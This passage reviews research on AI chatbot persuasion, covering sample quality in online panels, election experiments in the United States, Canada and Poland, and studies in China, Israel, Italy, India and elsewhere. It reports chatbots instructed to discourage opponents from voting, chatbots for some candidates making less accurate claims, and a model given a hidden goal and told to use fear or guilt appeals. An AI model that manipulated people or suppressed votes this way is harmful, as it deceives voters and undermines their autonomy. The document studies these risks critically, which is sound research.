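Other comparisons have found less agreement. Yanna Krupnikov and Adam Levine (2014) studied treatments that they expected to affect some groups more than others. Coppock reanalyzed their data and found a correlation of only 0.41 between the results from Mechanical Turk and those from the polling company YouGov. The formula predicts this, because the make-up of a sample matters only when people respond differently to the treatment.

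*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (Stagnaro et al., 2026) reports a survey of 13,053 people from nine volunteer sources, including Prolific, Lucid and CloudResearch Connect. Sources that used demographic quotas matched the population more closely, even on attitudes the quotas didn't cover. But their members often answered less carefully, so a researcher who switches from Prolific to a quota sample from Lucid may get a more representative sample but worse data.

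The survey included a classic wording experiment, in which Americans support more spending when asked about helping the poor than about "welfare". The average effect appeared in all nine samples, but it varied with people's party, race and age only in the more representative ones. Stagnaro and colleagues found that weighting could recover the average effect but not the missing differences between groups.

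This result matters for AI persuasion because researchers have often used differences between groups, or the lack of them, to argue that their findings apply to other populations. Lin and colleagues found no detectable difference by gender, education or race among people who had volunteered for online studies. But a panel's college graduates may resemble its other members more than graduates in general resemble non-graduates. The panel's average may be accurate even if its subgroup results are wrong. In that case, reweighting to a population with a very different mix would fail because it relies on the subgroup results.

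Tests of whether people respond alike can also miss small differences. Coppock tested for variation in the effects and found it in 1 of 40 comparisons in the original studies. On Mechanical Turk, where the samples were mostly larger, he found it in 8 of 40, before correcting for the number of tests. His simulations suggest that with 500 people in each group, the test would detect a variation of 0.2 standard deviations about 80% of the time, and one of 0.1 about 60% of the time. In the invented example, where heavy users move by 12 points and others by 8, the effects have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a variation of 0.08 standard deviations. The tests could easily have missed a difference of that size, which would still make the panel result 1.6 points too high.

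Peyton (2020) summed up earlier work on how much conclusions depend on who takes part: "not by much". Coppock and McClellan (2019) also got similar results when they repeated earlier experiments on Lucid, but they cautioned that "what worked for one experiment may not work for the next", which applies to any new kind of treatment.

### From short texts to conversations

None of the experiments in these comparisons used an AI conversation as the treatment, but their results may still apply to one. The short texts in Coppock's studies were mostly meant to change people's minds about policy, and they moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. Much of a chatbot's effect also seems to come from content that fits in a short text. In the British study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model.

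In August 2025, Walter (2025), *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, had Americans on Prolific either talk about immigration with a chatbot, talk with another participant who was trying to persuade them, or read a list of arguments. The chatbot and the human persuaders had the same list. All three formats were meant to move people towards the middle of a seven-step scale, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. If a conversation is mostly a way to deliver arguments, evidence that people in different samples respond alike to written arguments is relevant to chatbots too.

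But everyone who reads a paragraph gets the same treatment, while the amount of information people get from a conversation depends on how they take part. Someone who asks questions and stays for ten turns gets far more than someone who types "ok" twice and leaves. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion strategies gained about 0.3 points for each extra factual claim. As an illustration, if the same held between people, an engaged participant who drew out 25 claims would move 4.5 points further than a bored one who drew out 10, even if both responded equally to each claim. Panel members, who have signed up to type answers for money, may well be more engaged than average.

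In conversations, people's responses may also depend on how they feel about the chatbot, including whether they trust AI. That trust could hardly have affected how people read an unsigned paragraph about free trade in 2015. Conversations also have larger effects than short texts, so the differences between people can be larger too. If people's responses varied by a fifth around the average, the spread would be 0.4 points for a treatment that moves opinions by 2 points, and 2 points for one that moves them by 10.

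The studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled can't show whether the choice of panel matters more for conversations than for one-off messages. Seven of their twelve estimates come from one-off messages and five from conversations. All five conversation estimates come from Prolific, so there are none from another source to compare them with. Two of the five are from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), with 3,900 and 4,511 participants.

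### "Representative" samples in AI persuasion research

Researchers sometimes describe the samples in AI persuasion experiments as representative, but they usually mean quota samples. Survey companies often fill these quotas with software that sends willing panel members to surveys they are likely to qualify for (Jerit and Barabas, 2023). The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for pollsters in the United States, has advised against calling volunteer panels representative. The pollster Gary Langer repeated that advice at the association's 2026 conference (Langer, 2026).

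A sample described as "representative" can be drawn from a volunteer panel using quotas. The abstract of Walter's paper describes two experiments with "representative U.S. samples". For the first, in December 2024, Walter recruited 811 Americans on Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. They discussed American support for Ukraine with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. The persuasive version argued for keeping support at its current level, while a neutral version was meant to leave people's opinions unchanged. The persuasive chatbot moved people an average of 0.39 points closer to the middle of a seven-point scale.

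These participants matched the population on four traits, but Walter had selected them in other ways. They knew beforehand that they would discuss politics with an AI, so people who disliked the idea could stay away. They also had to pass two comprehension questions about the task. Walter then excluded everyone who chose the middle option at the start, which was the most popular answer, because the chatbot would have had nowhere to move them. Walter acknowledges that the results hold for the polarized part of a representative sample, "not for the population as a whole".

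Walter also reports that liberals and conservatives were about equally persuadable, and that experience with chatbots made no significant difference. The regression behind these statements doesn't test them. It estimates whether people with more chatbot experience changed their answers more or less across both groups together, including those who talked with the neutral chatbot. To find out whether experience is a moderator, Walter would have needed to add a term that multiplies it by the treatment:

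$$\text{change} = a + \tau \cdot \text{treated} + c \cdot \text{experience} + b \cdot (\text{treated} \times \text{experience}) + \text{error}$$

Here *b* is the slope that the formula for panel error requires, and the published regression leaves it out.

The second experiment also lacked an unpersuaded control group, because all three groups received persuasion. Walter had again removed people at the midpoint, so everyone started on one side or the other, and random changes in their answers would have moved them closer to the middle on average even without persuasion. The comparison between formats is still fair, but the drop in polarization within each group could partly reflect these random changes.

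Running the same AI persuasion conversation on a probability sample and a volunteer panel at the same time would answer the question much more directly, but no such experiment appears to have been published. The closest study in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues tested short propaganda texts written by GPT-3 on 4,116 people from Lucid.

The cost of such an experiment depends on how small a difference it needs to detect. Suppose that, after accounting for people's starting opinions, their final answers have a standard deviation of 15 points. Researchers would then need about 11,000 participants, half of them from the expensive random sample, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.6-point gap in the invented example. They would need only about 900 to detect a 5.6-point gap, which would mean the volunteer panel's result was twice the true one. Ruling out an exaggeration that large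 would therefore take about 450 people from a random-sample panel such as KnowledgePanel or AmeriSpeak, fewer than many survey experiments there already use.

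## AI persuasion in the American, Canadian and Polish elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports election experiments that used much the same procedure in the United States, Canada and Poland, with the Polish conversations held in Polish. These experiments are some of the most direct evidence on whether AI persuasion works beyond American and British panels. The chatbots changed opinions in all three countries, but the effects differed in size. People who talked with chatbots supporting opposing candidates ended up about 10 points apart on a 100-point scale in Canada and Poland, and only 3 points apart in the American presidential race. The difference may come from the participants, the candidates, the timing or the chatbots' instructions.

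### The four experiments

From 22 August to 5 September 2024, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans, about half from Prolific and half from CloudResearch Connect. The sample included 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump), rated how likely they were to vote, and said whom they would vote for that day. The researchers then randomly assigned them to choose either the policy issue or the personal characteristic, such as integrity, that mattered most to them. Participants wrote about their choice, exchanged three rounds of messages with a pro-Harris or pro-Trump chatbot over about eight minutes, and answered the main questions again.

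The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, with a second system that searched the web when necessary. The chatbot received the participant's earlier answers. Its goals were to win support for its candidate and to influence turnout, by encouraging people who already supported that candidate to vote and discouraging everyone else from voting.

Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the paper's supplement, the researchers described the AI beforehand as neutral and non-judgemental, and explained its real purpose only afterwards.

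In the week before the November 2024 election, 501 people in Massachusetts discussed Ballot Question 4, which proposed legalizing psychedelics, or a control topic with a chatbot. For strong supporters and strong opponents of the measure, the chatbot argued against their position or, in the control groups, argued that cats are better than dogs. People with less extreme views had no control group, and their chatbot argued for either a yes or a no vote.

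Lin and colleagues added the other two experiments during peer review. In Canada, 1,530 people discussed the Liberal leader Mark Carney and the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, 2,118 people discussed Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor of Warsaw, and his right-wing rival Karol Nawrocki. The researchers chose these elections for their timing and because Gordon Pennycook and Hause Lin had expertise on Canada and Gabriela Czarnek had expertise on Poland.

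The supplement breaks participants down by recruitment platform only for the American election. Its Canadian examples are all in English, so the experiment may have missed Canadians who mainly speak French.

### How far opinions moved

None of the election experiments had a group that discussed a neutral topic, so the main result is the difference between people who talked with one candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the other's. That difference adds together two effects in opposite directions. If one chatbot moves people 5 points towards Carney and the other moves them 5 points towards Poilievre, the difference is 10. The British study's average effect of 9.4 points is for a single chatbot compared with no persuasion. The Canadian and Polish differences are about that large, so each chatbot in those experiments had only about half the effect.

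The table gives the differences between opposing chatbots under the standard instructions, with 95% intervals in brackets. Preferences are in points on the 100-point scale, and stated votes are in percentage points.

| Election | Preference between the candidates | Stated vote for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski | Stated vote for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4) | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
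| Canada | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

Lin and colleagues also measured each group's change from before to after the conversation. In Canada, the pro-Carney chatbot moved people 4.6 points towards Carney (interval 2.7 to 6.4), and the pro-Poilievre chatbot moved them 5.2 points towards Poilievre (3.4 to 7.0). In Poland, the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot (2.7 to 7.8) and the pro-Nawrocki chatbot (2.9 to 7.5) each moved people 5.2 points towards its candidate. Before-and-after changes can include drift, but the two changes in each country add up to about 10 points, as expected if there was little drift.

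In all three countries, people who initially opposed a chatbot's candidate moved more on the preference scale than initial supporters did. This is partly because most supporters started at or very near the end of the scale and had little room to move further.

Changes in stated vote did not differ as clearly between the candidates' opponents and supporters. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share planning to vote for Harris by 2.1 pp (1.2 to 3.1), and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 pp (0.6 to 2.3). The estimated differences between opponents and supporters were only 0.2 and 0.7 pp, with margins of error of nearly 2 pp. Lin and colleagues suggest that the chatbots won over some opponents and made some supporters more likely to vote, so both groups' plans changed. In Canada, the differences between the groups were 1.6 and 2.6 pp, with margins of about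 4 pp. In their replies to referees, Lin and colleagues put the change at roughly 10 pp among Canadians and Poles who had not initially supported the chatbot's candidate.

In Massachusetts, the yes chatbot raised support for legalization among strong opponents by 14.8 points more than the control conversation did (6.0 to 23.7). The no chatbot lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). Among people in between, those who talked with the yes chatbot ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked with the no chatbot (17.0 to 28.5).

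The effect on how likely people said they were to vote was less consistent across countries. Trump and Harris supporters said they were about 2 points more likely to vote after talking with a chatbot that favored their candidate than with one that favored the opponent. In Canada there was no clear effect for either side. In Poland, Trzaskowski's supporters became 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote (1.0 to 7.8), but Nawrocki's did not. The Canadian intervals are wide enough to include the American result, so the data don't show that the two countries differ. Across countries, the evidence for persuasion is stronger than the evidence for mobilization.

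### What the chatbots needed in order to persuade

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to use facts and evidence. These chatbots relied on stories and comparisons instead. One compared Carney to a sea captain in rough water, then to a gardener tending the economy.

Without facts, the difference in effect between opposing chatbots fell by 5.9 points in Canada (2.5 to 9.3), to about 4, and by 7.7 points in Poland (3.7 to 11.8), to about 2. In Poland, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot no longer moved people detectably towards Nawrocki, and his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski (0.9 to 5.7). That may be a backfire, or it may be drift, since people who start near the end of a scale can hardly move except towards the middle.

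The same instruction therefore greatly weakened the chatbots in two countries and two languages. But Referee 3 called the prompt "extremely lobotomizing" because it banned critical thinking and counterevidence as well as facts. The chatbots that received it used fewer counterarguments and asked fewer thought-provoking questions. So the experiments show that facts and reasoning together matter, but not how much facts matter alone. Lin and colleagues didn't run this test in the American election, so the evidence there that facts matter is a correlation between the strategies chatbots used and how much people's views changed.

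They also tested two other sets of instructions in Poland, one of which told the chatbot to ignore the participant's views and concerns and give arguments meant for everyone. This reduced the effect by 1.6 points, with an interval from a 6.0-point reduction to a 2.9-point increase. The effect was therefore large even without personalization, although personalization may still have added several points.

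The other set told the chatbot to make its candidate more appealing, with no advice on how. The effect was 1.8 points smaller, again with a wide interval, from a loss of 6.3 to a gain of 2.7. Lin and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 24 in favour of no difference, meaning the data fit "no difference" about 24 times better than the alternative they tested. That figure depends on how large a difference the alternative assumes, and the interval still includes a sizeable loss. Even so, the chatbots clearly didn't need detailed instructions to persuade, and without them they were still polite and used plenty of evidence.

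### Accuracy in the three countries

The chatbots for right-leaning candidates made less accurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai describe the difference as substantial across countries, but it was much larger in the United States. Lin and colleagues had an AI system from Perplexity rate the accuracy of the claims from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points below the pro-Harris one. The pro-Nawrocki chatbot scored 6.3 points below the pro-Trzaskowski one under the standard instructions, and the pro-Poilievre chatbot scored 4.7 points below the pro-Carney one, averaged over both sets of instructions.

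Lin and colleagues checked the rating system in two ways. On 207 articles, its scores correlated at 0.79 with the average judgement of three professional fact-checkers. A panel of 801 Democrats and Republicans also tended to agree with its ratings of 80 statements from the American election experiment. Neither check used statements from the Canadian or Polish chatbots, so the ratings of those chatbots' statements are less certain.

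The less accurate chatbots were not more persuasive in any of the three countries. In Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a policy, those arguing for yes and no were about equally accurate, and the median accuracy rating was 90.

### How much remained after a month

Between 4 October and 2 November 2024, 1,936 of the 2,306 participants in the American election experiment answered a second survey, on average 41 days after the conversation. Lin and colleagues then estimated how much of each person's immediate change remained:

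$$\text{later opinion} - \text{opinion before} = a + p \cdot (\text{opinion after} - \text{opinion before}) + c \cdot \text{opinion before} + \text{error}$$

Here *p* is the share of the immediate change that was still present at the second survey. For candidate preference, it was 34% (23% to 44%), or 25% assuming everyone who skipped that survey had returned to their original opinion.

This analysis is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups because it follows people who changed their answers for any reason and assumes that the conversation caused the change. Lin and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable because only about eight minutes separated the first two measurements. When they compared the two chatbot groups directly at follow-up, about 26% of the original effect remained, which is less than one point on the scale, and they couldn't distinguish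 it from zero.

At the follow-up, people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 pp more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump one (0.4 to 5.5), but the effect on stated votes for Trump had vanished. The follow-up covered only this experiment, so it can't show whether the larger effects in Canada and Poland lasted longer.

### Why the American effect was smaller

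In the final figures, the Canadian and Polish effects were about three and a half times as large as the American one. The Canadian and American effects differed by 7.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.7, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. In draft passages in the *Peer Review File*, Lin and colleagues had described the Canadian and Polish effects first as two to three times larger than the American one, and then as larger by "an order of magnitude".

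But a great deal changed along with the country.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Harris and Trump | Carney and Poilievre | Trzaskowski and Nawrocki |
| Topic | A policy for half the participants, a personal characteristic for the rest | A policy | A policy |
| Instructions on voting | Encourage supporters, discourage opponents | Discourage nobody | Discourage nobody |
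| AI model | GPT-4o with web search | GPT, DeepSeek or Llama | GPT or DeepSeek |
| Date | Two months before the 2024 election | Before the April 2025 election | Before the May 2025 election |

The choice of topic explains part of the gap. In the United States, the chatbots had less effect when they discussed a candidate's character than when they discussed policy. The published regression implies a difference between opposing chatbots of about 3.8 points for policy conversations and 1.9 for character conversations. Since all the Canadian and Polish participants discussed policy, 3.8 is the fairer figure to compare with theirs, and using it reduces the ratio to a little over two and a half.

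The change of models probably explains little. With GPT alone, the effect was 11.0 points in Canada and 7.6 in Poland. Dropout can't explain much either. About one in ten Canadians and Poles left before the end, compared with 6% of the Americans who had answered the opening questions. Even if none of those who left would have been persuaded, the Canadian and Polish effects would still be about 9 points.

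The Canadians and Poles also did not seem to put in more effort than the Americans. Participants' first message to the chatbot averaged 32 words in the United States, 24 in Canada and 15 in Poland. Polish needs fewer words than English because it has no articles, but the example messages from Canada are in English too.

That leaves the three explanations that Lin and colleagues proposed.

#### Earlier exposure to information

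The first suggested explanation is pretreatment, meaning that Americans already knew a great deal about Trump in particular. Carney, by contrast, had become Liberal leader only in March 2025, and few voters outside Massachusetts had heard arguments about Ballot Question 4.

The spread of opinions fits this account. In the American experiment, people's starting opinions and the assigned conversation together explained 94% of the variation in their final opinions, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland. Americans' starting opinions were also further apart. But strong party loyalty would produce the same pattern, whether or not people knew much about the candidates. It would also leave more supporters at the end of the scale, where they could not move any further in that direction.

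The timing of the experiments fits a simple version of this explanation less well. Two of the referees dated their first report 17 April 2025, and Canada voted on 28 April, so the Canadian conversations probably took place in the last days of the campaign. The American ones took place two months before the vote. If a few weeks of campaign coverage were enough to make a chatbot's arguments familiar, the effect should have been smaller in Canada than in the US. Years of news about Trump might still matter more than weeks of news about Carney. To test that, researchers would have to measure what people know about the candidates before the conversation, for example with a short quiz.

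#### Two parties or several

A second possibility is that people are easier to persuade in countries with several competitive parties. Someone who plans to vote for a third party may have only a weak preference between the two leading candidates, and a weak preference may be easier to change.

The regressions imply that after the conversation about 90% of the Americans planned to vote for Harris or Trump and about 80% of the Canadians for Carney's or Poilievre's party, but only about half of the Poles planned to vote for Trzaskowski or Nawrocki in the first round. In one Polish conversation, the chatbot had to explain why a participant drawn to the far-right candidate Grzegorz Braun should back Nawrocki instead.

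But if uncommitted voters were the main reason for the larger effects, the Polish effect should have been well above the Canadian one. The two were almost identical, although the true difference could be as large as about 4 points given their margins of error.

Lin and colleagues also asked Poles how they would vote in a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, which took place on 1 June 2025. The chatbots changed the stated runoff vote for Trzaskowski by 11.4 pp (6.5 to 16.2) and for Nawrocki by 13.3 pp (8.1 to 18.4). Both effects were larger than in the first round, so limiting people to two candidates doesn't by itself make the effect small. A country where two parties have dominated for generations may still differ from one that holds a two-way runoff every few years.

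#### Mixed messages

The third suggestion concerns the chatbots' instructions. The American chatbots tried to win over their candidate's opponents while discouraging them from voting. One told a participant why Trump suited their concerns about judges, and in the same sentence said it would explain why their vote might not affect the result. Vargiu and Nai had warned about this contradiction as referees. For the experiments in Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues removed the instruction to discourage voting.

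Opponents said they were just as likely to vote as before, so the attempt to discourage them failed. It could still have weakened the persuasion, because it took up space in a conversation of only three rounds and may have made the chatbot seem less sincere. It also affected the opponents, who had the most room to change their minds. Nobody knows how large any such effect was, because no American received the newer instructions. An experiment that randomly assigned American voters to the older or newer instructions could settle the question cheaply at the next election.

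The rest of the wording carried over with few changes. The Canadian instructions described Carney and Poilievre as presidential candidates, although Canada has no president. The chatbots evidently persuaded people despite the error.

### Americans were not always hard to persuade

The Massachusetts experiment is the best evidence that nationality alone does not explain the gap. Its participants were also American, and their views shifted at least as much as those of the Canadians and Poles.

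These figures are not directly comparable. The 22.7 points in the middle group is the gap between two chatbots that argued for opposite sides, so each moved people by about 11 points if they were equally persuasive. The average across the whole sample, including strong opponents and strong supporters, is roughly 10 points per chatbot. The equivalent figures are about 5 points in Canada and Poland, and 1.4 in the American presidential race.

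The average for Massachusetts is somewhat inflated because nobody with a strong view talked with a chatbot that agreed with them, so everyone had room to move toward the chatbot's position. In the election experiments, by contrast, many people talked with a chatbot that argued for a candidate they already fully supported. The Massachusetts experiment also had a small sample from a single state and concerned a policy rather than a candidate. Still, the strong supporters of legalization, who moved least, moved about as far as the average Canadian or Pole.

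The effect varied more between two subjects within the United States than between the American and Canadian elections. This fits better with the idea that Americans have unusually fixed opinions about Trump than with the idea that they resist AI persuasion in general. Nationality could still make a difference, because nobody tested AI persuasion about psychedelics on Canadians or Poles.

### What three countries can establish

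Together, the experiments make it very unlikely that AI persuasion works only on American voters or only in English. The chatbots moved opinion in the intended direction in every election, for candidates on both sides, and about as strongly in Polish as in English.

The evidence on the size of the effect is much weaker. Three countries are too few to estimate a worldwide average, and the team chose them partly based on its own expertise, which favours places with established research networks. All three are rich democracies with competitive elections and widespread internet access. AI developers also had plenty of English and Polish text to train their models on. The results therefore offer little guidance on countries where people have less access to AI or where models write the local language badly.

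Nor can three countries show why the effects differed. For Canada and the United States, the comparison amounts to:

$$\text{Canadian effect} - \text{American effect} = \text{people} + \text{candidates} + \text{topics} + \text{instructions} + \text{models} + \text{date}$$

Each word on the right stands for the part of the gap that comes from that difference. With only one gap to explain and six possible sources, many combinations fit equally well. Adding participants to the same experiments would make the estimate of the gap more precise but wouldn't show where the gap comes from.

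To separate the effect of country from the effect of topic, researchers would need to have people in several countries discuss the same topics. They could recruit Americans, Canadians and Poles in the same month and randomly assign each person a topic, such as nuclear power, the retirement age or legal psychedelics. Some people could discuss another country's election, with Canadians talking about Harris and Trump and Americans about Carney and Poilievre. The models and instructions would be the same in every country, apart from the language, and each country would have a control group that discussed something neutral.

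If Canadians changed their views more than Americans on every subject, that would suggest the difference comes from the people or their surroundings. If both groups changed their views a lot on psychedelics but little on Trump, that would suggest the subject matters more. The same subject can be familiar in one country and new in another, so it would help to quiz participants on it beforehand.

Such an experiment would need about 2,200 people per country for each subject to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two countries in the gap between opposing chatbots. This assumes that opinions would vary as much as they did in the Canadian experiment. Covering two subjects in two countries would take roughly 9,000 people, about an eighth of the number in the British study.

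## Experiments in other countries and languages

Outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Poland, researchers have run few experiments on AI persuasion, and hardly any copy the design of the British study. These experiments differ in what they measure and what they compare the chatbot with, so their results aren't directly comparable with the British 9 points or the Polish 5. They are better evidence that chatbots can influence people elsewhere than of how large that influence is.

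### A vaccine chatbot for parents in China

The most useful evidence about people who don't take surveys for money comes from a study in ten Chinese middle schools. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, tested a chatbot that answered parents' questions about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. In most of China, parents pay for this vaccine themselves, at $48 a dose for a Chinese version or $183 for an imported one. Fewer than 5% of girls aged 9 to 14 had received it by 2022.

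Class teachers in Shanghai and Anhui Province recruited the parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. Among parents whose daughters had neither received the vaccine nor booked an appointment, about nine in ten joined and completed the first survey, a far higher share than online panels achieve. In the final sample of 2,671 parents, 30% lived in rural areas and 38% had no schooling beyond junior middle school.

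Hou and colleagues randomly assigned parents by class. Parents in 90 classes could use the chatbot for two weeks, while those in the other 90 got only the usual local vaccine promotion. By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked the vaccine for their daughters or had them vaccinated, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these parents had only booked. In the chatbot group, 17 girls had been vaccinated, compared with one in the other group. About 19% of parents in each group dropped out before the end. If none of them had booked, the figures would be 5.7% and 1.5%.

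Attitudes hardly differed between parents who had the chatbot and those who didn't. The share willing to vaccinate their daughters fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. Confidence in the vaccine rose a little in both, with no clear difference between them. Parents with the chatbot learned more, by 0.7 points on a ten-point test, and 49% of them consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others.

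A chatbot can therefore change what people do without detectably changing what they say they want. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports a similar mismatch. In one of its experiments, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.85 with how far their attitudes moved, but at −0.16 with the effect on their behaviour. In China, three-quarters of the parents were already willing, so there was more room to help them act than to change their minds. The parents asked a median of 12 questions, many about age limits, prices and appointments.

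The trial can't show how much of the increase came from the conversation. A school that asks parents to try a vaccine chatbot also reminds them about the vaccine, and the comparison group had no reminder. A second chatbot about, for example, children's diets would have separated the effect of the conversation from that of the reminder.

The chatbot worked among rural parents, who probably rarely appear in online panels. Bookings in rural areas were 8.8 times as common with the chatbot as without it, compared with 3.9 times for the whole sample. But the rural interval runs from 2.7 to 28.4, so the data don't show that rural parents responded more than others.

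### Conversations in Hebrew and Italian

Havin and Kleinman (2025) ran the study in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* entirely in Hebrew. They recruited 200 people aged 18 to 50 through public online groups and asked them five yes-or-no questions on Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat and whether the courts have too much power over the government. They then randomly assigned 50 people to each of four groups. Two groups discussed the questions on the messaging app Telegram, one with a GPT-4 chatbot and the other with a person. The other two read short paragraphs that a chatbot or a person had written. All participants knew whether the messages or paragraphs came from a chatbot or a person.

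People changed 19% of their answers after talking with the chatbot and 24% after talking with a person. The figures for written paragraphs were 18% and 21%. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, but with 50 people in each group, only a large difference would have reached significance.

Every group faced persuasion, so these percentages include changes people would have made anyway and are not treatment effects. Another comparison in the study avoids this problem. Havin and Kleinman gave each chatbot randomly chosen opinions, so chance decided whether it agreed with a participant on a question. People changed their answers more often after disagreement than after agreement, particularly in conversations. This is reasonable evidence that a chatbot changed some minds in Hebrew, on an ordinary messaging app and without a survey panel.

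The Italian project Talk2AI is larger but provides less evidence on whether persuasion occurred. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had people hold four weekly conversations in Italian about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. The software randomly assigned each person one of four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a small model from Mistral. After every conversation, participants rated how convinced they still were by their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

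Most people's conviction changed little from week to week, typically by about 10 points out of 100, and those who began highly convinced usually stayed that way. But every participant talked with a chatbot about the assigned topic, so the study can't be used to estimate a treatment effect either. Participants who are asked how much a conversation changed their views may also give the answer they think the researchers want (a demand effect), and the question doesn't measure the direction of the change.

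Carrillo and colleagues found that trust in AI was among the best predictors of self-reported change. This doesn't support the "only" in their title. Their best statistical model explained about a third of the variation in reported change, and trust could predict larger changes even if people without it were also persuaded. The interface encouraged people to challenge the chatbot in the first three rounds, for instance by offering a ready-made reply asking if it was sure. This may have made these conversations less persuasive than those in other studies.

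The panel company Bilendi invited 2,545 people who matched the Italian population aged 18 to 69. Only 814 finished all four conversations, and 770 remained after quality checks. The final sample was therefore self-selected, and the roughly seven in ten who did not finish may well have been less interested in talking with an AI every week.

### Comparing India with Britain and the United States

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* is the only one of these persuasion studies designed to compare countries. Researchers at Google DeepMind recruited 3,590 people in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India through crowd-working platforms. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Two-thirds of them discussed the topic for at least five turns with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model,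 which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In half of these conversations, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. The remaining participants read cards that favoured one option.

The cards were persuasive, so the study measures what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading. This table gives the share of people who started on the opposite side and switched, all three countries combined. The chatbot here is the version that was not told to manipulate people.

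| Subject | Switched after reading cards | Switched after talking with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% |

The chatbot's advantage over the cards depended heavily on the subject. It disappeared for supplements, partly because the supplement cards worked better than the others. The researchers had presented them as reviews from a focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' views and search results on the other cards.

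The paper reports that India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no clear difference. The researchers conclude that findings from one place don't necessarily generalize to another. However, these tests combine the participants in each country who talked with the chatbot and those who read the cards, so the differences in Indian participants' behavior don't show that the chatbot affected them differently.

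Suppose that 50% of Indians sign a petition after talking with the chatbot and 40% after reading the cards, while the British figures are 35% and 25%. Two-thirds of the participants in each country talked with the chatbot, so the combined rates are about 47% in India and 32% in Britain. This would look like a big difference between the countries, yet the chatbot added 10 percentage points in both. The comparison that matters is:

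$$(\text{chatbot} - \text{cards})_{\text{India}} - (\text{chatbot} - \text{cards})_{\text{Britain}}$$

In this example it equals zero. The researchers collected the data needed to calculate it and say they aim to release the data, so others may be able to calculate it without running a new experiment.

In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were more likely than the others to take actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus, even though fewer of them strengthened a view they already held. They may have been more responsive to the chatbot, or more willing to sign and donate regardless of what they had read. They also discussed Indian policies, such as replacing farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers, and chose between Indian investment funds. This made the tasks more realistic, but it meant that topics differed between countries. The paper reproduces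 the Indian materials in English. If participants saw them in English, the results cover only Indians who read English comfortably.

### One chatbot design in ten countries

People in different countries may also respond differently to the chatbot itself, whatever it argues. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) measured trust and engagement rather than attitude change. They first recruited 1,100 people through an international panel company: 200 in the United States and 100 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria and South Korea. Participants chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food.

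The average rating on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. These ratings are hard to compare because people in some countries choose the ends of survey scales more readily than people in others. A randomized experiment within each country avoids that problem because both groups use the scale in the same way.

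Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran a chatbot experiment with 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Some participants got a chatbot with a human name, a human emoji, informal language and an uneven response speed, while others got a plainer version. Separately, the researchers made the chatbot either warm and sociable or mainly factual.

Across all six countries, the most humanlike version of the chatbot led people to write more, but it made no difference to how many of 100 points they entrusted to the chatbot in a game. The researchers found signs of opposite reactions in Brazil and Japan. Brazilians who got a more humanlike chatbot were keener to use AI again, more inclined to see it as a friend and more likely to say they trusted it. Japanese participants scored lower on all three measures when the chatbot had the humanlike presentation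 without the warm manner.

These country results are tentative, as the researchers stress. Each version had only about 100 people per country. The study made 108 estimates, covering the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries. If the design had no effect, about five of these would still look statistically significant by chance. Even the basic effect on how humanlike the chatbot seemed was clear only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, although the paper's abstract describes it as reliable in every country.

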